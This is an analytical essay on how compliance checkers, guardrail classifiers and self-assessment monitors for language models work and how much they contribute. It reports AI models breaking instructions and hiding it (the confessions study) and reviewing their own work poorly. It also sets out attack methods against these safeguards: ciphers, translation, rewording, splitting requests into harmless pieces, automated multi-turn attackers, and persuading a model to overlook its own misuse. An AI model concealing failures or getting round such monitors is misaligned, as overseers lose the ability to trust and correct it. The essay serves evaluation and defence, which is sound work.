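A prompted judge has to interpret a rule afresh for each answer. If the rule is fixed, an operator can instead train a small model to recognise answers that break it. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a way to do this without collecting labelled examples. Mazza and Levi work for Plurai, a company that builds such checkers.

Their method starts with the rule and a few unlabelled examples. GPT-5-mini lists ways in which cases could vary, then writes borderline cases that should pass or fail. One copy of the model defends the intended label while two others judge it, over at most two rounds. If both judges come to agree with the label, the case joins the training set. Otherwise the generator uses their objections to revise the case, and the software discards it if the judges keep disagreeing with the label. The researchers made 1,000 training cases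 for each rule this way and fine-tuned small models on them.

In one of the tests, a checker must decide whether a research plan written by a model follows the instructions in its prompt. The original collection had 112 faulty plans, but all of them had the same fault, a missing tag at the end, so a checker could have scored perfectly by searching for that tag. The researchers restored the tags and set 30 plans aside as examples, leaving 82 good plans for the test. A person then introduced various faults to create 82 bad ones. The researchers made a separate test of 124 synthetic cases, which a person verified.

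| Checker | Accuracy on 164 plans | Accuracy on 124 synthetic plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 52% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 80% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B), prompted | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned | 87% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, fine-tuned | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, fine-tuned | 93% | 98% |

Half of the 164 plans were good, so guessing would score about 50%. With prompting alone, GPT-4.1-nano scored barely higher. If its errors were evenly split between good and bad drafts, using it in the loop described above would raise compliance among released answers from 80% to only about 81%. After fine-tuning, the same model was as accurate as any checker in the test.

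Mazza and Levi say their fine-tuned models consistently beat the alternatives, but on the plans a person had altered, the best fine-tuned model led GPT-5-mini by one percentage point, or fewer than two plans. The lead is larger on the synthetic plans, but those resemble the training data because a similar procedure produced both. The stronger argument for fine-tuning is that a much smaller model can do about as well as GPT-5-mini, which makes it cheaper to check every answer.

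The debate between copies of the model seems to improve accuracy a great deal. In a comparison of ways to prepare the training data, accuracy on human-prepared cases was 85% with the debate, 58% with no verification and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own cases.

Two of the other rules are closer to what an operator might put in a system prompt. One requires a set reply when a user repeats or rephrases the same message three times. GPT-5-mini detected violations of it with 94% accuracy and the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano with 96%. For the other rule, the models had to judge whether a text gives health advice. GPT-5-mini scored 73%, GPT-4.1 85% and the best fine-tuned model 89%.

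What counts as "advice" is hard to define. In one debate, a generated answer explained that a vaccine adjuvant is an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. One judge first classified this as health advice, then changed its verdict because the text didn't recommend anything. A rule against giving legal advice would raise the same question whenever an answer explained what the law says.

### Checking agents against company policies

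Rules for web agents can be harder to check, because a series of permitted actions may add up to a violation. For example, an agent may exceed the budget by putting two reasonably priced items in a shopping basket. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, built a test of about 60,000 pairs, each with a policy and a record of an agent's actions on a website. One policy forbids clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step.

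GPT-4o proposed the policies and the researchers curated them. A model applied most of the violation labels, following examples that people had labelled, and people reviewed doubtful cases. The researchers then trained PolicyGuard-4B, a small model that reads one policy and one record of an agent's actions and decides whether the agent broke the policy.

PolicyGuard-4B was right 90.1% of the time and took 22.5 milliseconds per case, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89.8% and took 1.2 seconds. When people labelled 287 of the pairs again, they agreed with the original labels only 89.8% of the time, so differences of a point or two between checkers mean little. When the researchers left one type of website out of training and tested on it, accuracy stayed fairly high, averaging 90.8% compared with 93.3% on familiar types.

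Safety classifiers did badly. Llama Guard 3 scored 42.5%, about the same as a program that answered "violation" every time would, since about 42.4% of the pairs in the collection were violations. Llama Guard 2 was right 57.5% of the time but caught almost no violations. Wen and colleagues conclude that safety and compliance with policies are separate problems.

The researchers also used PolicyGuard-4B in a simulation to check an agent's actions before it carried them out. The share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a policy rose from 10.20% to 16.33%. These percentages match 5 and 8 tasks out of 49, so the test may have been small. A checker can stop a forbidden action, but the agent still has to find a permitted way to complete the task.

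### Choosing the best of several drafts

eBay applies a version of the regeneration loop to documents for payment disputes, in which a buyer asks a bank or card company to reverse a charge. A model summarises the seller's evidence, such as delivery records, and the summary has to follow the payment network's rules. Agaram Sundar and Morabia, who work at eBay, describe software that generates several drafts at once and gives each a compliance score:

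C(y) = Σ wⱼgⱼ(y) / Σ wⱼ

Here y is the draft, gⱼ(y) is its result on check j, from 0 to 1, and wⱼ is that check's weight. The checks cover personal data, offensive content, format and rules specific to disputes. If the best draft reaches a chosen threshold, the software stops. Otherwise it generates more drafts until time runs out and keeps the one with the highest score. A person reviews cases that remain below the threshold.

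A draft can get a high score and still break a rule. Suppose the checks for personal data, offensive content, format and length have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A draft that is too long but passes every other check scores 90%, so the software would release it if the threshold were 90%. An operator can prevent this by making a rule mandatory instead of including it in the average.

A typical run makes five attempts within 20 seconds and reaches "91% compliance". The paper also uses "compliance" for the weighted score of a single draft, so the 91% probably isn't the share of documents that follow every rule.

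eBay also reports results from real disputes. With the system, it won 301 of 659 cases, or 45.7%. In a comparison group, it won 536 of 1,548, or 34.6%. The cases weren't randomly assigned, and the authors warn against concluding that the system caused the whole difference. Their breakdown supports this caution. Fraud disputes, which were easier to win in both groups, made up about three-quarters of the cases handled with the system but less than half of the comparison group. If both groups had the same mix of cases, the 11-point gap would shrink to about 3 points. Even that can't be credited to the checks alone, since the system also writes the summaries.

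### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS) builds GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other government services using only guidance published on GOV.UK. In July 2024, GDS decided to check the chatbot's answers. According to *Output guardrails* (2024), it had asked testers to try to make the chatbot misbehave, and they exposed problems that the team didn't think it could fix by rewriting the prompt.

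The team considered three designs. The first would call a language model separately for each rule, which would be flexible and show clearly which rule had failed, but would be slow and expensive. The second would put all the rules into one prompt and make a single call, which would be faster and cheaper but harder to inspect, and a complex prompt might fail. The third would fine-tune a model on many examples, which could improve accuracy but would need a large training set and retraining.

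GDS chose to make a single call to GPT-4o after each answer, partly to meet the deadline for a public pilot. Testing had shown good accuracy, though GDS published no figures. The team also chose to show users one general message instead of telling them which rule an answer had broken. It worried most about false positives, which would make the chatbot less useful, and was willing to miss some violations during a closed pilot.

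By November 2024, when the pilot began, the Government Digital Service had strengthened the measures that detect and block inappropriate output, but its *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) warned that people might still find ways around them. The service later moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, but the design stayed much the same. As of April 2026, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes a checker that sends the answer to a language model along with a numbered list of rules. The model returns "False | None" if the answer is acceptable, or 'True | "3, 4"' if it breaks rules 3 and 4. The rules cover, among other things, personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric.

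The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, an official transparency record from October 2025, describes a broader check. A second pass through a language model checks the answer for unsuitable advice and for language, tone or quality outside acceptable limits, and users receive the answer only after it passes. This separate check therefore enforces some of an operator's ordinary instructions, including those about tone.

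The exact rules aren't public. The Government Digital Service (GDS) published most of the software's code but kept the prompts private because testing showed that access to them would give attackers a significant advantage (*Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat*, 2025). The documents also don't describe a second attempt when an answer fails, or any program that compares an answer with a user's request for, say, 50 words.

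Before the model in GOV.UK Chat reads a question, ordinary code searches it for text that looks like an email address, phone number or card number. If the code finds any, the system rejects the question and tells the user. The model must write its output as structured JSON, which the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes as a way to keep the format consistent.

The Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat in two pilots with more than 10,000 users and about 26,000 questions. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 attempts to make the chatbot produce something inappropriate, all of which the safeguards stopped. That total covers checks on questions as well as answers, so it doesn't show how many attempts reached the answer check. It also excludes any successful attempt that nobody noticed.

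Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. GDS attributes this to its data scientists' work and to better models, and doesn't say how much the answer check contributed. It also hasn't published how often the check is triggered or how often it is wrong, so nobody outside the team can put real values of s and f into the formula.

Users waited an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer, though the answer check accounts for only part of that. In tests, they were more satisfied when answers came faster. GDS is considering streaming answers but says this would mean redesigning some of the safeguards.

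*Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026) announced the chatbot's full launch in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. More than 7,800 people had already used it there since a quiet release in March. Within days of the launch, the tax expert Dan Neidle was criticising its answers. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, he asked whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect tax-free childcare. The chatbot wrongly replied that the scheme had no upper income limit. Parents lose eligibility at a threshold of £100,000.

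If the system worked as documented, that answer passed the check. It contained no political rhetoric or personal data, and its tone was presumably fine. To catch the mistake, a checker would have had to compare the claim with the right page of guidance, which is much harder than looking for a category of unsuitable content. GDS has so far avoided the risk of inaccurate translations by not offering translation. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* reports that the service leaves it out because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate.

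### Slack's format check

Slack lists "output format validation" among the protections for all its built-in AI features. It says it may modify or block requests and generated content that fail its safety checks. Administrators can turn off the additional content safety filters, but the other protections, including format validation, stay on.

Slack doesn't explain what the format check tests or how often answers fail it. Slack's AI features can turn a written description into an automated workflow that other software has to run, so the check may only ensure that Slack's own programs can read the output. Such a check wouldn't compare an answer with the format a user had asked for.

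## Does a model's review of its own answer enforce anything?

GOV.UK Chat and eBay run a checker between the model and the user. A model can also review its own work. It may check a draft in its private reasoning before it answers, or software may prompt it to revise a finished draft. Either review can improve the answer the user receives, but only if the model detects and corrects its mistake. Software may also prompt the model for a verdict after the user has the answer. Anthropic has done this on a large share of Claude's traffic since June 2026, but the verdict concerns misuse and doesn't change the answer.

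### Checking a draft before answering

A reasoning model writes working notes, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. If asked for exactly 100 words on the water cycle, it might list the requirements, draft a paragraph, number each word, find that there are 130, cut 30 and count again. It then writes the answer, usually by copying the draft. Numbering the words helps because the model processes text as tokens, which don't match words one for one, and it would otherwise have to estimate the word count.

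The model controls each of these steps. It can skip the count, miscount, or change the wording as it copies. If it counts 104 words and starts the answer anyway, no other program stops it.

Models can learn to check their work through training. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, an experimental model trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The model began to go back over its earlier steps without any examples to imitate. That habit doesn't necessarily extend to word limits. DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general use, scored 83.3% on IFEval, while DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a reasoning trace, scored 86.1%.

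*When Thinking Fails* (Li and colleagues, 2025) found larger losses when comparing answers with and without reasoning on IFEval and on a test with more complicated instructions. Most models did worse when they reasoned first, and Llama 3 8B's score on IFEval fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Reasoning helped with some formats and exact wordings, but the models also overlooked simple rules or added material that broke them. Internal measurements showed that the models gave less weight to the text of the instructions when they reasoned.

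*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on mathematics problems with added rules about things like length, language and keywords. The best model followed all the rules in only about half of its answers. Compliance tended to fall as the reasoning grew longer. Repeating the rules at the end of the reasoning restored some compliance, but the models then solved fewer problems. This suggests that compliance falls partly because thousands of tokens of reasoning separate the rules from the answer.

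A trace can also mention a rule without testing the draft against it. *Light-IF* (2025) calls this "lazy reasoning" and describes training that rewards models for previewing the requirements and checking the answer before they give it. Models trained this way followed complex instructions better. So the effect of reasoning seems to depend on how the model has learned to use it. That would explain why reasoning helped Qwen3.5 27B on ComplexIF but hurt Claude Opus 4.6 on MultiChallenge.

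### Asking the model to revise

In a prompted second pass, the model writes a complete answer. The software then sends it a message such as "Review your answer and find any problems", followed by another that asks for an improved version. Users can also send these messages themselves. The model that wrote the draft has to find its own mistakes, whereas in the regeneration loop a word counter or second model decides whether the draft failed.

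An early paper, *Self-Refine* (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks when models criticised and rewrote their own work. One task was to write text containing every word on a long list, an ordinary instruction that a program can check.

Huang, Chen and colleagues looked at that task again in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) and found that revision had mostly been making up for a badly written instruction. The requirement to include all the words was clear in the request for feedback but not in the original prompt for the first draft. With those prompts, revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When the researchers put the requirement plainly in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

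They found the same problem in mathematics. GPT-4 answered 95.5% of a sample of school problems correctly at first, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies had reported gains because their software used an answer key, which a chat service doesn't have, to stop the model from revising once it had reached the right answer.

A little arithmetic shows why revision can do harm. Let p be the chance that the first draft is good, r the chance that the model repairs a bad draft, and h the chance that it spoils a good one. After revision, the chance of a good answer is:

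p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

This is higher than p only if (1 − p)r is greater than ph, so the better the first drafts are, the larger r has to be relative to h. When 80% of first drafts are good, the model has to be more than four times as likely to repair a bad draft as to spoil a good one. When 95% are good, it has to be more than 19 times as likely.

Training can make them more careful. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which Google DeepMind rewarded a model for its second attempt at a problem, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of mathematics problems:

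| | First answer right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| After this training | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% |

All the percentages are shares of the whole set. The training mostly taught the model to leave right answers unchanged and barely affected how many wrong answers it corrected.

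Models may also be worse at finding mistakes in their own text than in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) inserted identical errors into models' own answers and into users' messages. The models often corrected the error only when it was in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error prevented most of these failures, so the models could correct the errors but often didn't start to without a cue.

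The old finding therefore no longer holds for every model. Models trained with reinforcement learning now correct some of their mistakes in the reasoning trace, before they write an answer. But the clearest gains are on problems where a program could grade the attempts during training. These gains are little evidence of whether a model can tell that its own answer sounds unfriendly.

A second pass comes closer to enforcement than a private check does, because the software runs it every time and the rewritten answer replaces the first. But it corrects only the faults that the review identifies. If the review of a 130-word answer finds no problem with its length, the software sends all 130 words.

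### Anthropic's verdict after the answer

Anthropic announced self-assessment on 16 October 2026, after about four months of use. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a step that follows each of Claude's responses:

1. Claude finishes its response.
2. The software adds a short instruction to the conversation. Anthropic's illustration is "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation".
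3. Claude writes a compact verdict. It covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.
4. Anthropic uses the verdict for monitoring and offline review.

According to Business Today, the self-assessment system covers every Claude model released since Fable 5 but doesn't block harmful requests by itself. Anthropic still relies on its real-time safeguards for that, including classifiers that run separately from the main model. Self-assessment uses the main model itself and begins only after the response is written, and the user doesn't see the verdict.

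Using the same model saves a lot of computing, because Claude has already processed the conversation and the software stores the results in what is called the KV cache. For a 5,000-token conversation, a separate reviewer has to process all 5,000 tokens, while Claude processes only the short instruction and its own verdict.

Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bengali news report that credits India Today, says the verdict adds about ten tokens and under 2% more computing. Ten tokens are barely enough for a sentence of explanation, so the figure probably describes the usual case, in which Claude marks a conversation as harmless and has nothing to explain.

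The report contrasts this with the 24% that Anthropic's earlier safeguards added, which matches the 23.7% added by the classifiers Anthropic described in 2025. That comparison favors self-assessment, because Anthropic has since designed the cascade that starts with a linear probe, which it expects to add only about 1%. Self-assessment may not use less compute than the best real-time check, but it covers many more kinds of misuse.

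### What the detection figures measure

Zhang and colleagues measured self-assessment on Fable 5 by comparing its verdicts with those of a stronger classifier, a model prompted to look for harmful conversations. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false positive rate was 1%.

These figures measure agreement between two models, so a harmful conversation that both miss doesn't count as an error. If the stronger classifier mislabels a harmless conversation, a correct self-assessment is counted as wrong.

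Because most conversations are harmless, a false positive rate of 1% can still produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 100 of every 100,000 conversations. Self-assessment would flag 78 of those and about 1,000 of the other 99,900, so only about 7% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's. The true share of harmful conversations may be higher or lower, but this example shows why the verdict needs a priority score, which lets reviewers start with the most serious cases.

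It also shows why Anthropic might not want these verdicts to block anything. Refusing in 1% of harmless conversations would annoy many users. Anthropic's probe-based system stops only about 0.05% of all queries.

For offline review, the errors matter less and the wide coverage matters more. An ordinary classifier looks for the categories its developers chose, while Claude can use all its knowledge of how people cause harm. Prothom Alo reports that when researchers removed examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data in a test, Claude still detected 90% of such cases.

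Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and has helped them improve their other classifiers. In the most serious case Prothom Alo describes, from August 2026, the system detected more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual abuse material or related activity linked to a single customer, which Anthropic reported to law enforcement. A flag can have serious consequences for the person behind an account, even though it doesn't stop the response that caused it.

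### How can a passive flag defend against attacks?

Prothom Alo also gives results from Anthropic's internal cybersecurity tests, in which people deliberately tried to get past the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Attackers' success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Self-assessment alone | 54% |
| A dedicated safeguard that blocks in real time | 25% |

The middle row is puzzling, because a flag that blocks nothing shouldn't reduce the harmful help an attacker receives. Prothom Alo doesn't explain the scoring. Most likely, either an attack counted as successful only if it got harmful help without being detected, or the researchers treated every flagged attack as stopped. Under either rule, the 54% leaves out attackers who got harmful help but were flagged.

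If the three tests used comparable attacks, self-assessment caught 25 of every 79 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (about 32%), and the dedicated safeguard stopped 54 (about 68%). Both shares are well below the 94% agreement on high-priority conversations, which isn't surprising because the attackers were trying to deceive the reviewer and people in ordinary traffic mostly aren't. According to Business Today, Anthropic accepts that self-assessment may miss harmful activity, especially when someone tries to get around it.

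O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a prompt may persuade Claude both to help with an attack and to see nothing wrong when it reviews the conversation, because the prompt is still there. A separate moderation model understands less, he argues, but is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model. He expects companies to combine self-checks, which can detect subtle misuse spread over several messages, with fixed controls that the model can't bypass.

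The attack results are consistent with his argument but don't prove it. The dedicated safeguard may have done better because Anthropic built it for cybersecurity, not because it was a separate model. Separation is also a matter of degree. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, and an exchange classifier reads the attacker's prompt too, but it has a different task and different training, and it hasn't just written several pages complying with that prompt.

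### Could the same step check ordinary instructions?

If a user asks Claude for 100 words about the water cycle and Claude writes 130, self-assessment should find the conversation harmless. That result would be correct, because the model is instructed to assess safety. The software could just as easily add a different question, such as "Did your answer follow every instruction?", with about the same amount of computation.

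OpenAI researchers tried something similar in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), which Zhang and colleagues cite among the research that self-assessment builds on. After a version of GPT-5 had answered, the researchers asked it for a "confession": a list of the instructions it was supposed to follow, an account of whether it had followed each one, and a note of anything it was unsure about. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty. Admitting a failure didn't lower the reward for the answer, so the model had less incentive to hide one.

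The model often confessed to failures that its answer had concealed. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so it doesn't show how often the model confessed when it failed. Even an honest confession can miss a failure that the model hasn't detected. For example, a model that miscounts its 130-word answer as 100 words can report that it met a 100-word limit.

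The researchers presented confessions as a proof of concept. A service could use them to warn the user or to choose between several answers, but it would have to hold each answer back until the model had finished its confession. Anthropic avoids that delay by sending the response before the self-assessment, so even if the model reported the extra 30 words, Anthropic would find out only after the user had the answer.

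## How much compliance comes from training and how much from the check?

A check can change an answer only if it acts before the user has that answer. Running the same model with the check on and then off measures the check's effect. In the best-documented test, from 2025, a pair of classifiers changed the outcome of about 82 in every 100 attacks and added about 4 refusals per 1,000 ordinary conversations.

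### Holding the model fixed

Researchers can measure the check's effect by having a model answer the same requests with and without it, keeping the weights, system prompt and grading the same. If 80% of the answers follow the rules with the check off and 95% do with it on, the check accounts for only the additional 15 percentage points.

Comparing two companies' products can't show how much compliance comes from the check, because the products differ in training as well as in checks. The choice of test requests matters just as much. A check for weapons advice will look almost useless in a test on ordinary traffic, which rarely involves weapons, but essential in a test on people trying to break the rules, and both results can be correct.

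### Attacks on a 2024 model

*Constitutional Classifiers* applied this method to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers combined known tricks, such as ciphers, translation and rewording, into attacks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. They discarded any attack that failed on a model without safety training, because safeguards could not explain that failure. The test used 5,681 attacks built from tricks that had not been used to expand the classifiers' training data.

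With safety training alone, 86% of the attacks succeeded. Adding one classifier on the request and another on the answer reduced this to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. So out of every 100 attacks, training stopped 14 and the two classifiers together stopped about 82 more.

The paper also includes a comparison using a sample of prompts that paid testers had written while trying to defeat an earlier version of the classifiers.

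| Safeguards in place | Attacks built by combining tricks | Sample from paid testers |
|---|---|---|
| None | All succeed, by selection | About 16% succeed |
| Safety training | 86% | About 14% |
| Training and a request classifier | – | 2% |
| Training and both classifiers | 4.4% | 0.5% |

The two columns give nearly the same split, although their figures look very different. In the sample from paid testers, training stopped about 2 of the 16 attacks that would have worked on an unprotected model, or one in eight. In the other test, it stopped about one in seven. In both, the classifiers then stopped around 95% of the remaining attacks. The figures for the paid testers are rounded, so the close match may be partly luck.

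The right-hand column also separates the effect of checking the request from the effect of checking the answer. Most of the improvement, from 14% to 2%, came from the input filter, a classifier that read only the request. The classifier that read the answer lowered the rate from 2% to 0.5%. Its share looks small partly because the researchers added it last, after the input filter had stopped many attacks that the second classifier might have caught.

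The version that produced these results refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. An improved version did better against the same attacks, with a false positive rate of about 1.74%, but the testers hadn't had a chance to design attacks against it.

Replaying old attacks probably makes a check look more effective than it is, because real attackers change their approach when something blocks them. In the live exercise, testers submitted 113 reports of methods that they thought worked. None got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but nine did so for more than six. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set the goal of finding a single method that worked on every question, since a partial success would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's reason was that a novice would need reliable help with nearly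 every step of making a weapon. That is a fair reason to care most about complete success, but someone who lacks only one step needs only one answer. The 86% and 4.4% figures avoid this problem because they count each attack separately.

### The same classifiers on ordinary traffic

On ordinary Claude.ai traffic, these classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The difference between this figure and the 82 points among attackers is almost entirely due to who sent the requests.

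Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, and 1,000 of them are attacks like those in the test. With training alone, 860 of the attacks would succeed, compared with 44 with the classifiers. The share of all requests that end without a harmful answer would rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, from 99.9914% to 99.9996%, even though the classifiers would prevent about 95% of the harmful answers. If the 0.38% rate of extra refusals held, the classifiers would also cause around 38,000 of them, nearly all in harmless conversations.

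The check therefore accounts for almost none of the total compliance here, but it secures compliance in most of the cases where training had failed to.

Training doesn't account for all of the 99.9914% either, since a model without safety training would also give a harmless answer to a question about soup. In ordinary traffic, most compliance with rules against dangerous help comes from people not asking for anything dangerous. A word limit is different because the model has to fit its answer to the limit every time a user sets one.

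### The limit that a flag rate sets

Providers rarely publish tests with a check switched off, but they sometimes publish a flag rate, which sets a ceiling on what the check can have done. An answer that the check leaves alone reaches the user exactly as the model wrote it. If the check intervenes on a share f of answers, compliance with the check on can differ from compliance with it off by at most f:

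|compliance with check − compliance without check| ≤ f

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a flag rate of 0.05%, so the check could have changed at most 5 answers in 10,000. Any false positives among those flags would make its contribution smaller. For example, if three of the five flagged answers were harmless, the check prevented at most two bad ones.

With Claude Fable 5, a flag can send a user's later messages to another model for about an hour, so a count of interventions has to include every answer the other model writes. Over 95% of sessions have no fallback, a figure The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also reports, but it counts sessions and so gives little information about single answers.

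A flag rate also depends on how much the provider chooses to block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including a margin of questions that were very likely harmless. Within a few weeks, it rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The drop came from changing what was blocked, so the earlier, higher rate doesn't measure how much danger the check was preventing.

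One reason to be cautious about the 0.05% ceiling is that it covers only one check, and a service may run several. It doesn't limit how many answers a separate malware classifier might change, for example. A ceiling for all the checks together would require knowing the share of answers that at least one of them changed.

The ceiling also counts every changed answer equally, however much it matters. At 0.05%, a service with 100 million queries could have 50,000 changed answers, and one of those might matter more than all the rest. Stopping a few answers can also spoil a long project. *Constitutional Classifiers* includes a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project has ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The researchers acknowledge that real steps aren't independent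 or equally hard.

A check may affect even answers it never examines, because a provider could use the conversations it flags to train its next model. Switching off the check later wouldn't undo that training. Anthropic lists training models to resist disguised requests as a direction for future work, so this effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

A check can also change what people ask. This may have happened in the sample from paid testers, where only about 16% of attempts worked even on a model with no safeguards. The researchers think so few worked because testers had altered the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. A flag rate would not measure this effect.

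Some people may not try to misuse a well-guarded model at all, or may go to a less guarded one. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people misused Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The absence of Fable 5 from these cases is only weak evidence that its classifiers put people off, because it came out in June and nobody could have chosen it for most of that period.

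### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights but have different safeguards, so comparing them comes close to testing a released product with its safeguards on and off. Anthropic ran both on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%) after an average of 27 turns, by which point the model had often done a good deal of work.

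A test on the Firefox browser gives a rough idea of how much difference the flags make. Mythos 5 produced a complete working attack in 88.4% of 250 trials, while Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback, succeeded 8.8% of the time. Anthropic didn't publish a separate score for Fable 5, so the drop from 88.4% to about 8.8% is inferred from how the fallback works.

Training evidently did not stop the model from writing these attacks. That may have been deliberate, because vetted partners use the same weights and need this ability to defend their systems. In these tests, nearly all of Fable 5's compliance with the rule against offensive cyber work comes from the check. The tests included only cyber tasks, so we can't draw conclusions about ordinary users from them.

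Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could talk to a model for up to 400 turns and start again from an earlier point when something blocked it. The attacker completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Lack of ability can't explain the 5%, because Fable 5 is more capable than Opus 4.7, which could usually do these tasks. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifiers, because the models have different weights and the figures don't separate refusals by the model from blocks by the classifiers.

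Within a few hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a way past the check that got Fable 5 to answer single cyber questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one. The institute described these results as interim.

When a model's weights aren't public, only the provider can switch off the check, so outsiders can seldom repeat such comparisons and have to rely on what the company chooses to report. In a letter to Anthropic about three security incidents, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that the company hadn't fully said which period, models and kinds of test its review of 141,006 runs covered.

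### Eleven months with the filter off

Anthropic once switched off a check by accident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biological weapons classifiers didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate them. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access, most of them able to hold open-ended conversations, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

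Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the humans had written and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from people whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen deliberate attacks. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations on topics with both good and bad uses.

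The evidence can't show that training was enough without the check. Contractors doing paid work are mostly not trying to build weapons, and their conversations were mostly short. If none of them asked for dangerous help, the result doesn't show how the model would have responded to such a request. Many of the vendors who hired them screened too little to rule out a malicious applicant, but that means only that an attacker could have been among them.

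The scan could also miss cases because it covered only the human side of each conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attackers who split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and have the model put them together. Such a request can look innocent until the model starts to answer. Staff read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so they could find its false positives but not its misses.

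There was also no matching group of contractors with the filter on, so even a perfect scan would have measured only the harm that occurred without the check, and we still wouldn't know how much of it the check would have prevented.

The episode is better evidence about flag rates. The classifiers recorded no flags on this traffic for eleven months because they weren't running. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a blog post about the episode, argues that a lack of flags doesn't show that a monitor is working, and recommends regularly testing it with material it should catch. The flag rate still sets an upper limit on the check's effect when the check is off, because a check that never flags anything changes nothing. But a rate of zero doesn't show whether the model behaved well. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic now thinks similar gaps are more likely to exist elsewhere.

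### The system prompt as a third source

Even with the check switched off, a model's compliance depends on its system prompt as well as its training. Anthropic's tests before the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 found that the model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and could improve in some areas of child safety. Anthropic says that updates to the system prompt on claude.ai "largely dealt with" these problems, and that it is working to fix them through training in later models.

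The fix changed no weights and didn't require another program to read the answer. But it works only in conversations that begin with that system prompt. Operators who build services on the API write their own system prompts, so their users may not get the benefit.

A system prompt works only because training has taught the model to follow one, so it is hard to separate how much each source contributes to compliance. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20% of answers, a better system prompt cuts that to 5%, and a check catches 90% of the remaining failures. The check would then miss failures in 0.5% of answers.

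| | Failures without the check | Failures with the check | Points gained from the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system prompt | 20% | 2% | 18 |
| Better system prompt | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 |

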